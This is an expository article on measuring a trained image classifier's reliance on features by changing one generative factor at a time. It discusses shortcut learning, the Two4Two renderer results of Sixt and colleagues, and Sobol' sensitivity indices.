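# Measuring which features a neural network relies on by changing one generative factor at a time

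## What it means for a trained network to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn a rule from labelled examples rather than following one that a person wrote. Usually many rules fit the same examples, so the people who trained a network may not know whether it relies on the animal's shape, its colour or the lawn behind it. One way to find out is to generate the pictures with a program whose settings the experimenter controls, change a single setting, and measure how much the network's output changes.

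### Classifiers, training and generators

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 30,000 in all. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes the classifier as a map from those 30,000 numbers to a label. The network's weights determine this map. They are adjustable numbers, and a large network has millions of them.

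The network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so two classes, A and B, need only a single logit ℓ, the score for A minus the score for B. The probability of A is then 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). A logit of 0 means even odds, +2 means 88% for A, and −2 means 12% for A. The sign of the logit gives the predicted class, and its size shows how far the image is from the point where the prediction would switch. A change to the image can therefore change the logit without changing the predicted class.

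Training starts from random values called the initial weights. The procedure feeds in labelled images and computes a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each image pushes the logit by an amount equal to the correct answer (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability of A. If the network gives an image of class A a 60% probability of being A, the image pushes the logit up with strength 0.4. Any weight change that moves the logit in the correct direction lowers the loss on that image, whichever property of the image it works through. A number called the seed fixes the initial weights and other random choices, such as the order of the images, so two runs with different seeds generally end with different weights.

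Because a network could memorise its training images, developers hold some images back as a test set. They usually split one collection at random, so the test images have the same patterns as the training images. If cows stand on grass in the training images, they do in the test images too.

A generator is a program or model that turns a list of settings into an image. It gives full control over what varies from one image to the next, which is not possible with photographs. Each adjustable setting, such as object colour, background colour or size, is a generative factor. Some generators are hand-written renderers, and others are trained networks. dSprites, a widely used set of simple drawn figures, contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions, for a total of 737,280 images. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021)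 added colour as a factor with four values, which raised the total to 2,949,120.

### Present, predictive, used

Suppose the objects in a set of training images have colours. One can claim that colour is present in the images, that colour predicts the label, or that the trained network uses colour. These claims are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

Presence is the weakest claim, even if it means that the colour can be read from the network's internal activity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images of shapes in various textures and colours through untrained networks, then fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the upper layers. The classifier recovered the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network. With images of large letters built out of small copies of another letter,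 it recovered either letter more than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 4.3%. In networks trained to classify one feature, the irrelevant features became harder to read but could still be recovered at above-chance rates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes random single-layer networks whose activity reveals, for every pair of inputs, whether both are on. It concludes that a claim of use needs evidence about what the network goes on to compute.

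A feature that carries information about the label is a cue, and its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines predictivity for two classes coded +1 and −1 and a feature with value z as the probability that the label equals the sign of z. It is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. Predictivity is a property of the data and can be computed before any network exists, which is a reason to doubt that it can reveal what a network will use.

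Their experiments support this doubt. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. When they drew the circle larger than the square, the network's answers followed the circle more than a statistically optimal classifier's would, even where the circle was the less reliable cue. Enlarging the circle increased what they call its availability, which is how easily a network can extract a cue from the input, regardless of how predictive the cue is.

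A trained network's use of a factor, or reliance on it, is how much the network's output changes when that factor changes and the others stay fixed. A small example helps show why no weaker test can establish reliance.

### The red circle and the blue square

Suppose every training image shows either a red circle, labelled A, or a blue square, labelled B. A network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape will both label every training image correctly. They will also label every test image correctly, because the test set contains only red circles and blue squares, so adding more such images would not distinguish them. The two networks give different labels only when the image shows a blue circle or a red square.

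Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Three very simple networks have the logits 4c, 4s and 3c + s.

| Image | Label in training | Logit 4c | Logit 4s | Logit 3c + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | A | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Blue square | B | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Blue circle | never shown | −4 | +4 | −2 |
| Red square | never shown | +4 | −4 | +2 |

On the training images, the three produce identical predicted classes, probabilities and losses.

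Gradient descent does not break the tie. Suppose the logit is ac + bs, where a and b are the trained weights. Because c equals s in every training image, a and b always receive the same update, so the difference between them keeps its initial value. A run that starts at a = 1, b = −1 can arrive at 3c + s, while a run that starts at a = −1, b = 1 arrives at c + 3s after exactly the same sequence of losses. In this toy model, the seed alone determines which cue dominates. Real networks have many layers and do not treat their inputs so evenly, so experiments are needed to find out how much the seed matters for them.

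Scimeca and colleagues built the general version of this set-up. If colours and shapes form the rows and columns of a grid, the training images lie on its diagonal, where each colour occurs with only one shape, and the images that reveal which cue a network follows lie off it. They score a network on the whole grid once for each cue, with that cue as the correct answer. With L classes, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% when colour is the correct answer and exactly 1/L when shape is. In the two-class example that is 50%, as the column for 4c shows. So no network can score perfectly on two cues at once.

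Shortcut learning is the practical reason to ask which cue a network has learned to use. A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but does not define the class. In this example, colour is a shortcut if A means "circle" and shape is a shortcut if A means "red", and the training images fit both readings. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many known failures under this heading. One classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to base its prediction on how common pneumonia was there. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem persists in large vision-language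 models. Some shortcuts are largely invisible to the eye. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so that the JPEG settings correlated with the class, strongly in some versions and weakly in others. Training on a strongly correlated version raised accuracy on test photographs with the same correlation and lowered it on the unaltered ones.

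### Changing one factor and comparing predictions

The method follows from the definition of reliance. The researcher generates two images whose settings differ in only one factor, runs both through the trained network, and subtracts the first image's logit from the second's. If z is the original list of settings, z′ the same list with one entry changed, g the generator and f the network's logit, the difference is f(g(z′)) − f(g(z)). Repeating this over many image pairs gives an estimate of how strongly, how often and in which direction that factor moves the prediction. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* with Two4Two, a generator of abstract animals made of blocks.

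Studies of discrimination use the same reasoning. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, Shukla (2025) describes an experiment in which faculty members judged résumés for a laboratory manager post. The résumés were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and the faculty favoured John. Such a test is in one respect easier to run on a trained network with fixed weights, because the network can process both images of a pair without the first affecting its output for the second, whereas a person who has read one version of a résumé cannot judge the other afresh.

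The networks 4c and 3c + s put all four images in the table in the same classes, so a test that compares their predicted classes on blue circles and red squares cannot tell them apart. But changing a red circle to a red square leaves the logit of 4c at +4 and lowers that of 3c + s from +4 to +2. The network 3c + s therefore relies on shape to some degree, though not enough to change its predicted class on any of these images.

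Testing a network on an image that sets two cues against each other shows which cue it follows, but reveals little about how much it depends on either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise this objection to a well-known experiment. The experiment used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks rely on texture above all. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

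This is closer to a measurement of reliance, but filters are imprecise. In the paper's own checks, the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place and removed about a fifth of the measured shape. If a network loses accuracy on the filtered images, the cause may be the lost texture or the lost shape. With a generator, the experimenter can change the texture setting without changing the shape setting.

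### In what sense the result is ground truth

Researchers often call the outcome of such comparisons ground truth. The term is fair in the sense that the experimenter changed only the colour setting, so the change in the logit is an effect of that setting on this network's output. The result does not depend on any theory of what happens inside the network, and anyone with the same weights, generator and pairs of settings will get the same numbers.

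Reliance on a feature is a property of the trained network, not of the dataset. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) formalizes this for prediction models in general with a quantity called model reliance. To measure it, one switches the values of one variable between randomly drawn cases and compares a fixed model's error after the switch with its error before. The main definition is the ratio of the two errors, but the paper also mentions their difference, which is the only version that makes sense when the original error is zero. In the red-circle data, with equal numbers of both classes, switching colour raises the error of network 4c from zero to one half, because a colour drawn at random fits the label half the time. The error of network 4s stays at zero on the same data, so the difference must lie in the networks.

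Networks trained on the same data can rely on different features. Sixt and colleagues point out that the importance of a feature also depends on the architecture (the network's layout), the optimisation process and the initial weights. Geirhos and colleagues give a small example in which the architecture matters. They trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the class. They note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

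Someone who adds a colour bias to a dataset knows that colour predicts the label, but still has to measure whether a given network relies on colour. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of the network should reflect the relationship in the data or the network's reliance on it.

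## Changing one factor at a time in rendered images

The formula of a toy network such as 3c + s shows how much it relies on each feature, but the reliance of a network with 261 million weights has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues measured it with images from Two4Two, a renderer with ten adjustable factors. They also chose how each factor related to the class in the training data, so we can compare the cues in the data with the network's reliance on them.

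### Two animals made of eight blocks

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a software library that draws two abstract animals, called Peeky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks. Four blocks in a row form the spine, and each end of the spine has a pair of legs, one block above and one below. One pair always stays extended. The other pair slides parallel to the spine, and its position defines the class. The animal is a Peeky if these legs have moved towards the middle of the body and a Stretchy if they have moved outwards.

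The leg position is a number from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the movable legs are level with the last block of the spine. The nine other factors are the animal's colour and the background's colour (each on a scale from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (anywhere from cubes to spheres), the bending of the spine, three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll), and the horizontal and vertical position in the picture. The library picks a random value for each factor and passes the values to Blender, a 3D graphics program, which renders the image.

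A researcher creates a bias by making the distribution of a factor depend on the class. Schuessler and colleagues give a short example in which the yaw angle lies between −45 and 0 degrees for one animal and between 0 and 45 degrees for the other, so the direction of the turn reveals the class. The dependency can also be subtler. For example, colour might predict the class only when the animal has turned beyond a certain angle.

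The older BAM dataset consists of cut-out objects pasted onto photographs of scenes, and Sixt and colleagues considered it hard to build more than one bias into such images. In Two4Two, several biases can coexist, even on the same pixels. For example, a block's colour and roundness occupy the same part of the picture. Covering that part would remove both, but the renderer can change the colour without changing the roundness.

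If the legs settled the class in every image, a network could classify perfectly from the legs alone, so the designers let the leg positions of the two animals overlap. In the dataset of Sixt and colleagues, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely, and a classifier that uses only the legs can do no better than guess. Schuessler and colleagues write that such an overlap ensures that a network will use biases that predict the class. That is a reasonable expectation, but the measurement still has to establish whether it holds.

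If each class draws its leg positions evenly from its own range, about 7.7% of the images (0.04 out of 0.52) fall inside the overlap. A classifier that read the legs perfectly elsewhere and guessed inside the overlap would be right about 96.2% of the time. The network that Sixt and colleagues trained reached a test accuracy of 96.7%, which is so close to the legs-only score that it does not show whether the network uses colour at all.

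### Why colour adds information and shape does not

Sixt and colleagues biased two factors besides the legs, in different ways.

Block shape follows the class over most of the range of leg positions. From 0 to 0.45, where the animal is clearly a Peeky, most blocks are rather cubic. From 0.55 to 1, where it is clearly a Stretchy, most are rather round. Between 0.45 and 0.55, where the classes overlap, all shapes are equally common. Roundness alone therefore predicts the class better than chance, but it adds no information once the leg position is known, because leg position determines the class outside the overlap and shape is unrelated to the class inside it. That is, P(Stretchy | legs, shape) = P(Stretchy | legs) at every leg position.

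Colour helps to tell the animals apart only where the legs do not. Inside the overlap, Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. This tendency fades away from the centre until all colours are equally common in both animals. P(Stretchy | legs, colour) therefore differs from P(Stretchy | legs) between 0.48 and 0.52.

The dataset is useful for comparing two ways of predicting reliance from the data, because they rank colour and shape differently. Colour is spread more evenly over the dataset than shape, which Sixt and colleagues say makes the colour bias harder to see. Ranking the factors by how strongly each one alone is associated with the class would presumably put shape above colour. Ranking them by how much information each adds about the class once leg position is known puts colour first and gives shape a value of zero, so an ideal classifier that could read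 leg position exactly would ignore shape.

A real network may still learn to use roundness, because roundness agrees with the class in most training images and using it lowers the loss on them. Roundness can also be easier to see than the position of the legs. The yaw angle covers the full circle, so some animals stand nearly end-on to the viewer. In those images it is presumably hard to see how far the legs have moved along the spine, but roundness is visible from every side.

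The remaining seven factors are independent of the class, and Sixt and colleagues expected the network to ignore them. Background colour, yaw and the two position factors are spread evenly over their ranges. Bending, pitch and roll cluster around zero, with roll staying very close to it.

### From image pairs to three numbers

To make an image pair, Sixt and colleagues drew a new value for one factor and kept the other nine fixed. Each pair gives the change in the factor, Δz, and the change in the logit, Δℓ. They summarised many such pairs for each factor in three ways.

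The prediction flip rate is the share of pairs in which the network calls one image a Peeky and the other a Stretchy.

The median absolute logit change is the median of |Δℓ|. It reflects even logit changes too small to alter the predicted class.

The R² of changes adds direction. It comes from an ordinary least-squares fit, which finds the straight line α + βΔz that lies closest to the observed logit changes. With a bar for the mean and a hat for the value on the line,

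R² = 1 − Σ(Δℓᵢ − Δℓ̂ᵢ)² / Σ(Δℓᵢ − Δℓ̄)².

A value of 1 means that the change in the logit is an exact linear function of the change in the factor. A value of 0 means that the size and direction of the factor's change don't help a linear model predict the change in the logit.

For example, suppose a factor changes by −0.6, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.6 across four pairs. If the logit changes by −1.2, −0.6, +0.6 and +1.2, the median absolute change is 0.9 and R² is 1. If the logit instead changes by +1.2, −0.6, −0.6 and +1.2, the median absolute change is still 0.9, but the best-fit line is flat and R² is 0.

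### Results for the ten factors

Sixt and colleagues obtained the following values.

| Factor | Relation to the class in the data | Prediction flip rate | Median absolute logit change | R² of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | defines it, with overlap | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | adds information in the overlap | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | correlated, adds nothing | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
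| Vertical position | none | 2.96% | 0.597 | 0.007 |
| Background colour | none | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Yaw | none | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Roll | none | 2.26% | 0.413 | 0.001 |
| Bending | none | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Pitch | none | 3.50% | 0.627 | 0.000 |
| Horizontal position | none | 3.38% | 0.581 | 0.000 |

Changing the legs has the largest effect on every measure. The median logit change is 2.493, enough to move an image from a probability of 50% to 92%. The prediction flips in 41.68% of pairs. If new leg positions are drawn evenly from the whole range, about half fall on the same side of the class boundary as the old one, so even a network that perfectly followed the legs, the factor that defines the class, would flip in only about 50% of pairs.

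Colour ranks second on every measure, and its median change would take an image from a probability of 50% to 71%. Colour, which adds information, therefore has a larger effect than shape, as Sixt and colleagues had expected. But shape still has an R² of 0.307, whereas it would have no effect on the ideal classifier. Neither ranking of the cues in the data would have correctly predicted shape's effect on the network.

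The flip rate of factors unrelated to the class surprised Sixt and colleagues. Changing the background reversed the prediction in 2.64% of pairs, not far below the 3.92% for shape. Changing the bend of the spine reversed it in 3.64% of pairs, and the median logit change of 0.605 was larger than for shape. By these two measures alone, the network relies on this bend about as much as on the roundness of the blocks.

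This is because both measures ignore whether the logit rises or falls. Redrawing any of the seven unrelated factors moves the logit by a median of 0.4 to 0.7, and shape's median, 0.577, is near the middle of that range. A change of this size can flip the sign of a logit that starts near zero, and the flip rate counts flips in both directions. Making blocks rounder tends to move the logit one way, and making them more cubic tends to move it back. For bending, a straight line fitted to the changes explains none of the variation in how the logit moves. The R² values for shape and bending therefore differ by 0.307, although their flip rates differ by only 0.28 percentage points.

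Sixt and colleagues describe the flips from unrelated factors as random in direction, which for some factors is slightly more than the linear fit can show. For example, yaws of 0 and 360 degrees give the same picture, so a straight line would describe any effect of yaw poorly. A turn that brings the legs into clearer view might also raise the logit of a Stretchy and lower that of a Peeky, which would appear as scatter around the fitted line. A low R² for yaw therefore shows only that increasing yaw does not consistently shift the network's output towards one animal.

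Even an unrelated factor is likely to have some effect. Schüßler, first author on the 2021 paper, writes in the dissertation *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* that every pixel or feature is marginally relevant to the model.

### How many pairs, and how large the error is

Sixt and colleagues do not state how many image pairs they compared, but the flip rates strongly suggest 5,000. All ten rates are multiples of 0.02%, which is one pair in 5,000, and no smaller number of pairs fits them all. With 10,000 pairs, the rates would be multiples of 0.01%, and the chance of all ten being even multiples would be about one in a thousand. With 5,000 pairs, changing the legs would have flipped the prediction in 2,084 pairs, colour in 354, shape in 196, bending in 182 and roll in 113. The errors below depend on this inference.

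For a flip rate p estimated from n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 5,000, it is 0.70 percentage points for the legs, 0.36 for colour, 0.27 for shape, 0.26 for bending and 0.23 for the background. The flip rates for shape and bending, 3.92% and 3.64%, differ by 0.28 points. If the two factors were measured on separate pairs, the standard error of that difference is 0.38 points, so the difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The same is true when shape is compared with pitch, yaw and horizontal position.

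This conclusion might not hold if the same 5,000 starting images were used for every factor, because the comparison would then depend only on the images that flipped for one factor and not the other. In that case, the 14 extra flips for shape would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if at least 164 of the 182 images that flipped for bending also flipped for shape. Some overlap is likely, since images near the decision point flip easily, but an overlap that large would be surprising.

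Other gaps in the flip rates are real under the same assumptions. The flip rate for colour is about seven standard errors higher than for shape, and the rate for shape is about three and a half higher than for the background. The rate for bending is also nearly three standard errors higher than for the background, although neither factor is related to the class. So two factors can have reliably different flip rates even when they don't differ in how they relate to the class in the training data.

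The sampling error of R² for shape is about 0.01 by the usual approximation, far smaller than the gap between shape's 0.307 and bending's 0.000. With 5,000 pairs, a factor with no linear effect would have an R² above 0.0008 only about 5% of the time. The values for background (0.006) and vertical position (0.007) are well above that, so both factors probably have a consistent direction, though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

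Sixt and colleagues write that they resampled the factors but don't say from what distribution, which is a more awkward gap in the description. Suppose they drew each new shape from the shapes that are common at the animal's current leg position. Most Peekies would then change from one nearly cubic shape to another, and the logit would probably change little. If they drew it from all shapes equally, many pairs would compare cubes with balls. The reported numbers could differ a good deal between the two cases even if the network were equally sensitive to each unit of roundness. For instance, doubling the spread of the shape changes would raise the R² from 0.307 to 0.64 if the slope of the line and the scatter around it stayed the same.

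The choice also affects how to interpret the results for the unrelated factors. Roll in the dataset has a standard deviation of only about 1.35 degrees. If the new values came from that distribution, half of the redrawn rolls differed from the old ones by less than about 1.3 degrees, and the median logit change of 0.413 would mean that the network's output is very sensitive to tilts a person would hardly notice. If the new values were drawn uniformly from the permitted range of −45 to +45 degrees, a change of that size would not be surprising.

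### How far the hidden features move

Sixt and colleagues also looked one step before the logit. Their network first turns the image into a long list of numbers, the feature vector h, and then computes the logit as a weighted sum, ℓ = w·h + b, where w is the list of the classifier's weights and b is a constant. When a factor changes and the feature vector moves by Δh, the logit therefore changes by

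Δℓ = w·Δh = |w| |Δh| cos θ,

where |Δh| is the length of the movement and θ is its angle to w. Movement along w changes the logit fully, and movement at a right angle to w leaves it where it was, however long the movement is. The last column below multiplies the mean length by the cosine of the mean angle, which gives a rough figure for the part of the movement that counts.

| Factor | Mean length of the movement | Mean angle to the weights | Part along the weights |
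|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 70.8 | 79.9° | 12.4 |
| Animal colour | 53.8 | 85.3° | 4.4 |
| Block shape | 66.9 | 88.5° | 1.8 |
| Background colour | 60.3 | 89.7° | 0.3 |
| Bending | 68.9 | 89.8° | 0.2 |

How far a factor moves the features has almost nothing to do with how much the network relies on it. Bending moves the features nearly as far as the legs do, and colour, the second most influential factor, moves them the least of the ten factors. The angle between the movement and the weights distinguishes the factors. Even the legs move the features mostly at right angles to the weights, but about a sixth of that movement points along them. For the seven unrelated factors, the mean angle is between 89.7 and 90.0 degrees.

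This network behaves this way because it is invertible, which means that it can run backwards to recover the image from its features and some channels that it sets aside along the way. A changed background must therefore alter the features or those channels. That change can be large and still have almost no effect on the classification.

Individual movements can deviate from a right angle even when the mean angle is 90 degrees. The angles for bending have a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees. If that is the spread over individual pairs, a typical pair moves slightly towards one class or the other, and these deviations cancel in the average. This is consistent with the other results for bending, a median logit change of 0.605 and an R² of 0.000.

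The average angles depend on the order of the two images in each pair, which Sixt and colleagues do not state explicitly. Swapping the images turns an angle of 79.9 degrees into one of 100.1, so a mean of 79.9 makes sense only if the calculation used a consistent order, for example with the legs always moving outwards.

### One network and one training run

Sixt and colleagues stress that reliance depends on more than the data, but they measured only one trained network. Schüßler reprints the same ten rows without adding a second network.

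The network is also unusual. Sixt and colleagues made it invertible so that they could generate altered images from it for a user study. It uses the Glow architecture and has 687 layers, of which the classifier uses the first 641. One term in the training loss rewarded correct classification, and a second pushed the features towards a standard normal distribution so that running the network backwards would give realistic images. Sixt and colleagues note that the second term can also constrain what the network learns. An ordinary convolutional network trained only to classify the same images might weigh colour and shape differently, but the experiment does not show by how much.

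The standard errors above describe how much the numbers would vary if someone drew another 5,000 pairs for the same network, and they would shrink towards zero with enough pairs. They do not cover differences between networks, and a second network trained with another seed could rely on shape to a different degree. Colour's lead over shape is well established for the network that Sixt and colleagues trained, but finding out whether it is typical of networks trained on this dataset would require training several more and measuring each with the same image pairs.

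## What comparing image pairs measures and what it can miss

In the Two4Two network, changing the bend of the spine flipped predictions about as often as changing the shape of the blocks, yet the R² of changes was very different for the two factors. To interpret such numbers, it helps to know which property of the network a large set of image pairs can measure. The theory comes from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how the inputs of a computer model, such as a simulation of a chemical reaction, affect its output.

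### Half the mean squared change

Together, the generator and the network form one function from factor values to the logit, ℓ = F(z₁, …, zₖ). If the experimenter draws each factor at random, independently of the others, the logit varies from image to image. Its variance V, the mean squared distance from its average, measures the total variation the factors cause.

Pick one factor, zⱼ, and let u stand for the values of all the others. The two images of a pair share u and have two independent draws of zⱼ, so their logits ℓ and ℓ′ are two independent draws from the same distribution. For any two such draws, the mean squared difference is twice the variance, because each draw contributes the variance once and the cross term averages to zero:

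E[(ℓ′ − ℓ)² | u] = 2 Var(ℓ | u).

Averaging over u, then dividing by 2V, gives

Tⱼ = E[(ℓ′ − ℓ)²] / 2V = E[Var(ℓ | u)] / V.

This is the total-effect index of the factor. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) proved the equality for any single factor or group of factors. *Analysis of variance designs for model output* (Jansen, 1999) describes the numerator as the variance expected to remain when every factor except this one is known. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) traces the formula to a 1982 Russian publication by Šaltenis.

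Redrawing every factor at once produces an image unrelated to the original, and the mean squared difference between the two images' logits is 2V, the denominator of the index. The index is therefore the mean squared change from redrawing one factor divided by the mean squared change from redrawing all of them. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) gives the index in this form.

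In practice, the experimenter estimates the averages from a finite number of pairs. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends this estimator because it cannot be negative and equals zero when the true index is zero. If a network ignores a factor completely, every pair has a difference of exactly zero, so even a small sample gives the right answer. Estimators that subtract one average from another lack this property. The number of images needed is also modest. N starting images and k factors require N(k + 1) images, or 55,000 for 5,000 starting images and the ten factors of Two4Two.

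The redrawn value must not depend on the old one. For a factor with two equally likely values, half of the redraws leave the image unchanged, so an experimenter who always switches the value will get twice the correct index.

### An effect that depends on another factor

A factor can affect the logit by itself or only in combination with others. The first-order index isolates the first kind of effect:

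Sⱼ = Var(E[ℓ | zⱼ]) / V.

To compute it, one averages the logit over all images with a given value of zⱼ and measures how much this average varies as the value changes. Saltelli and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix the factor.

When the factors are independent, V splits exactly into a part for each factor alone, a part for each pair, a part for each trio, and so on. Sⱼ contains only the part for zⱼ alone, whereas Tⱼ contains every part that involves zⱼ. With three factors, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) point out in *sensobol* that ten factors give 1,023 parts, 45 of them for pairs, so analysts usually compute just the first-order and total indices. A factor takes part in an interaction if its Tⱼ is larger than its Sⱼ. If the two are equal for every factor, the logit is a sum of separate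 contributions.

A network might have the logit 3a + bc, where a, b and c each take the values −1 and +1 with equal chance. Here b could be the roundness of the blocks and c the direction in which the animal faces. Making the blocks round raises the logit by 2 when the animal faces right (c = +1) and lowers it by 2 when the animal faces left.

The variance of 3a is 9 and that of bc is 1, so the logit's variance is 10. Redrawing a changes its value half the time, and each change moves the logit by 6. The mean squared change is therefore 18, and dividing half of that by 10 gives a total effect of 0.9. Redrawing b also changes its value half the time, but each change moves the logit by only 2, so the mean squared change is 2 and the total effect is 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.1 for c. The three total effects add up to 1.1 because the interaction between b and c counts toward both.

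The first-order effect of b is zero. The term bc is +1 as often as −1 whether the blocks are round or cubic, so the average logit does not depend on b. Sobol′ gives a chemical analogy in which the amounts of two elements matter little separately, but the compounds that contain both matter a great deal.

Two of the measures that Sixt and colleagues used also give zero for b. The flip rate for b is 0% because the logit is 3a plus or minus 1, so it always has the same sign as a. The R² of changes is zero because the logit change equals c times the change in b, and c is positive and negative equally often, so the best straight line through the changes is flat. Yet the network does use b, since replacing it with a constant would introduce a mean squared error equal to 20% of the logit's variance.

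Sorting the pairs by c reveals the interaction. The logit change equals the change in b when the animal faces right, and minus the change in b when it faces left. R² is 1 within each group, but pooling the groups cancels the two effects.

The flips that Sixt and colleagues called random in direction may follow a rule that involves several factors, even if they look random when only one factor is considered. If the renderer adds no random noise, the starting value and the other factors fully determine the direction of each flip.

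### Curves and angles

The R² of changes has an exact relation to the total effect when the factors are independent and the experimenter redraws them from their own distributions. Under those conditions, the covariance between Δz and Δℓ is twice the covariance between z and ℓ in single images. The variance of Δz is twice the variance of z, and the variance of Δℓ is 2VTⱼ. Putting these into the formula for a straight-line fit gives

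R² of changes = ρ² / Tⱼ,

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the factor and the logit over single images.

R² is the fraction of a factor's total effect that a straight line captures, so it doesn't measure how large that effect is. Suppose the logit in the example had an extra term 0.01d, where d is another factor that takes the values −1 and +1. The R² for d would be exactly 1, because every change in d moves the logit by 0.01 times that change, but its total effect would be about 0.00001. An R² near 1 shows that a factor's effect is close to linear, but researchers need another number to show that the effect matters.

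R² can be low for two reasons, since ρ² ≤ Sⱼ ≤ Tⱼ. Curved effects make ρ² smaller than Sⱼ, and interactions make Sⱼ smaller than Tⱼ. For b in the example, the whole gap between ρ² and Tⱼ comes from interactions. For a U-shaped effect, curvature alone reduces ρ² to zero.

Suppose a network's logit is z² − 1/3, where z is an animal's horizontal position, spread evenly from −1 to +1. The network relies only on position, so the first-order and total effects of position are both 1. It puts animals near either edge in one class and animals near the middle in the other, and redrawing the position changes the predicted class in 49% of pairs. But the R² of changes is 0, because moving to the right lowers the logit on the left half of the picture and raises it on the right half, and these changes cancel. Saltelli and colleagues note that the first-order index equals the squared coefficient of a standardised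 linear regression only when the relationship is linear.

A straight line is a poor fit for angles such as yaw anyway, and the R² of changes also depends on which direction the programmer chose as zero degrees. If yaw were spread evenly over the full circle and the logit were its sine, R² would be 6/π², or about 0.61. If the logit were the cosine, R² would be 0, even though the two curves differ only by a quarter turn. The total effect is 1 in both cases.

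A better fit for angles would use the changes in both the sine and the cosine, which would give an R² of 1 for either curve. It would still fail for a network that responded to whether the animal stood side-on or end-on, because that pattern repeats every half turn. Fitting that pattern requires the sine and cosine of twice the angle.

### The objection to changing one factor at a time

Statisticians have long criticised experiments that change one factor at a time. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered a geometric proof that such experiments are inefficient. They criticised the common practice of changing each factor in turn from one central setting while holding the others at their central values.

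If every factor has a scale of the same length, the possible settings fill a cube with one dimension per factor. This kind of test can reach only settings inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two factors, the ball is a circle covering 79% of a square. With ten, it fills 0.25% of the cube, so Saltelli (2016) writes that the typical analysis of a ten-factor model leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

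That percentage exaggerates the difficulty for functions that behave similarly across the whole cube, such as a plain sum. Interactions are a more serious problem. Suppose b and c can now take any value between −1 and +1 in the logit 3a + bc, and the test starts from the central setting, where all three factors are 0. Moving b or c alone leaves bc at 0, so the test measures no effect for either factor. Puy and colleagues make the general point that varying factors around their nominal values cannot reveal interactions.

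The traditional alternative is a factorial experiment, which varies the factors together. In the two-valued version of the example, it uses all eight combinations of a, b and c. Multiplying each logit by its value of bc and averaging over the eight images gives 1, the coefficient of the interaction. Ten factors at two levels need 1,024 images, few enough for a renderer to produce. But two levels cannot reveal a U-shaped effect, and ten levels for each of ten factors would take ten billion images.

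Repeating one-at-a-time changes from many randomly chosen settings answers much of the objection. The statistician Max Morris proposed this in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). As *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) explains, Morris divided each change in the output by the size of the step to get an elementary effect, then computed the mean and standard deviation of these effects for each factor. The standard deviation is large when a factor's effect is nonlinear or depends on other factors.

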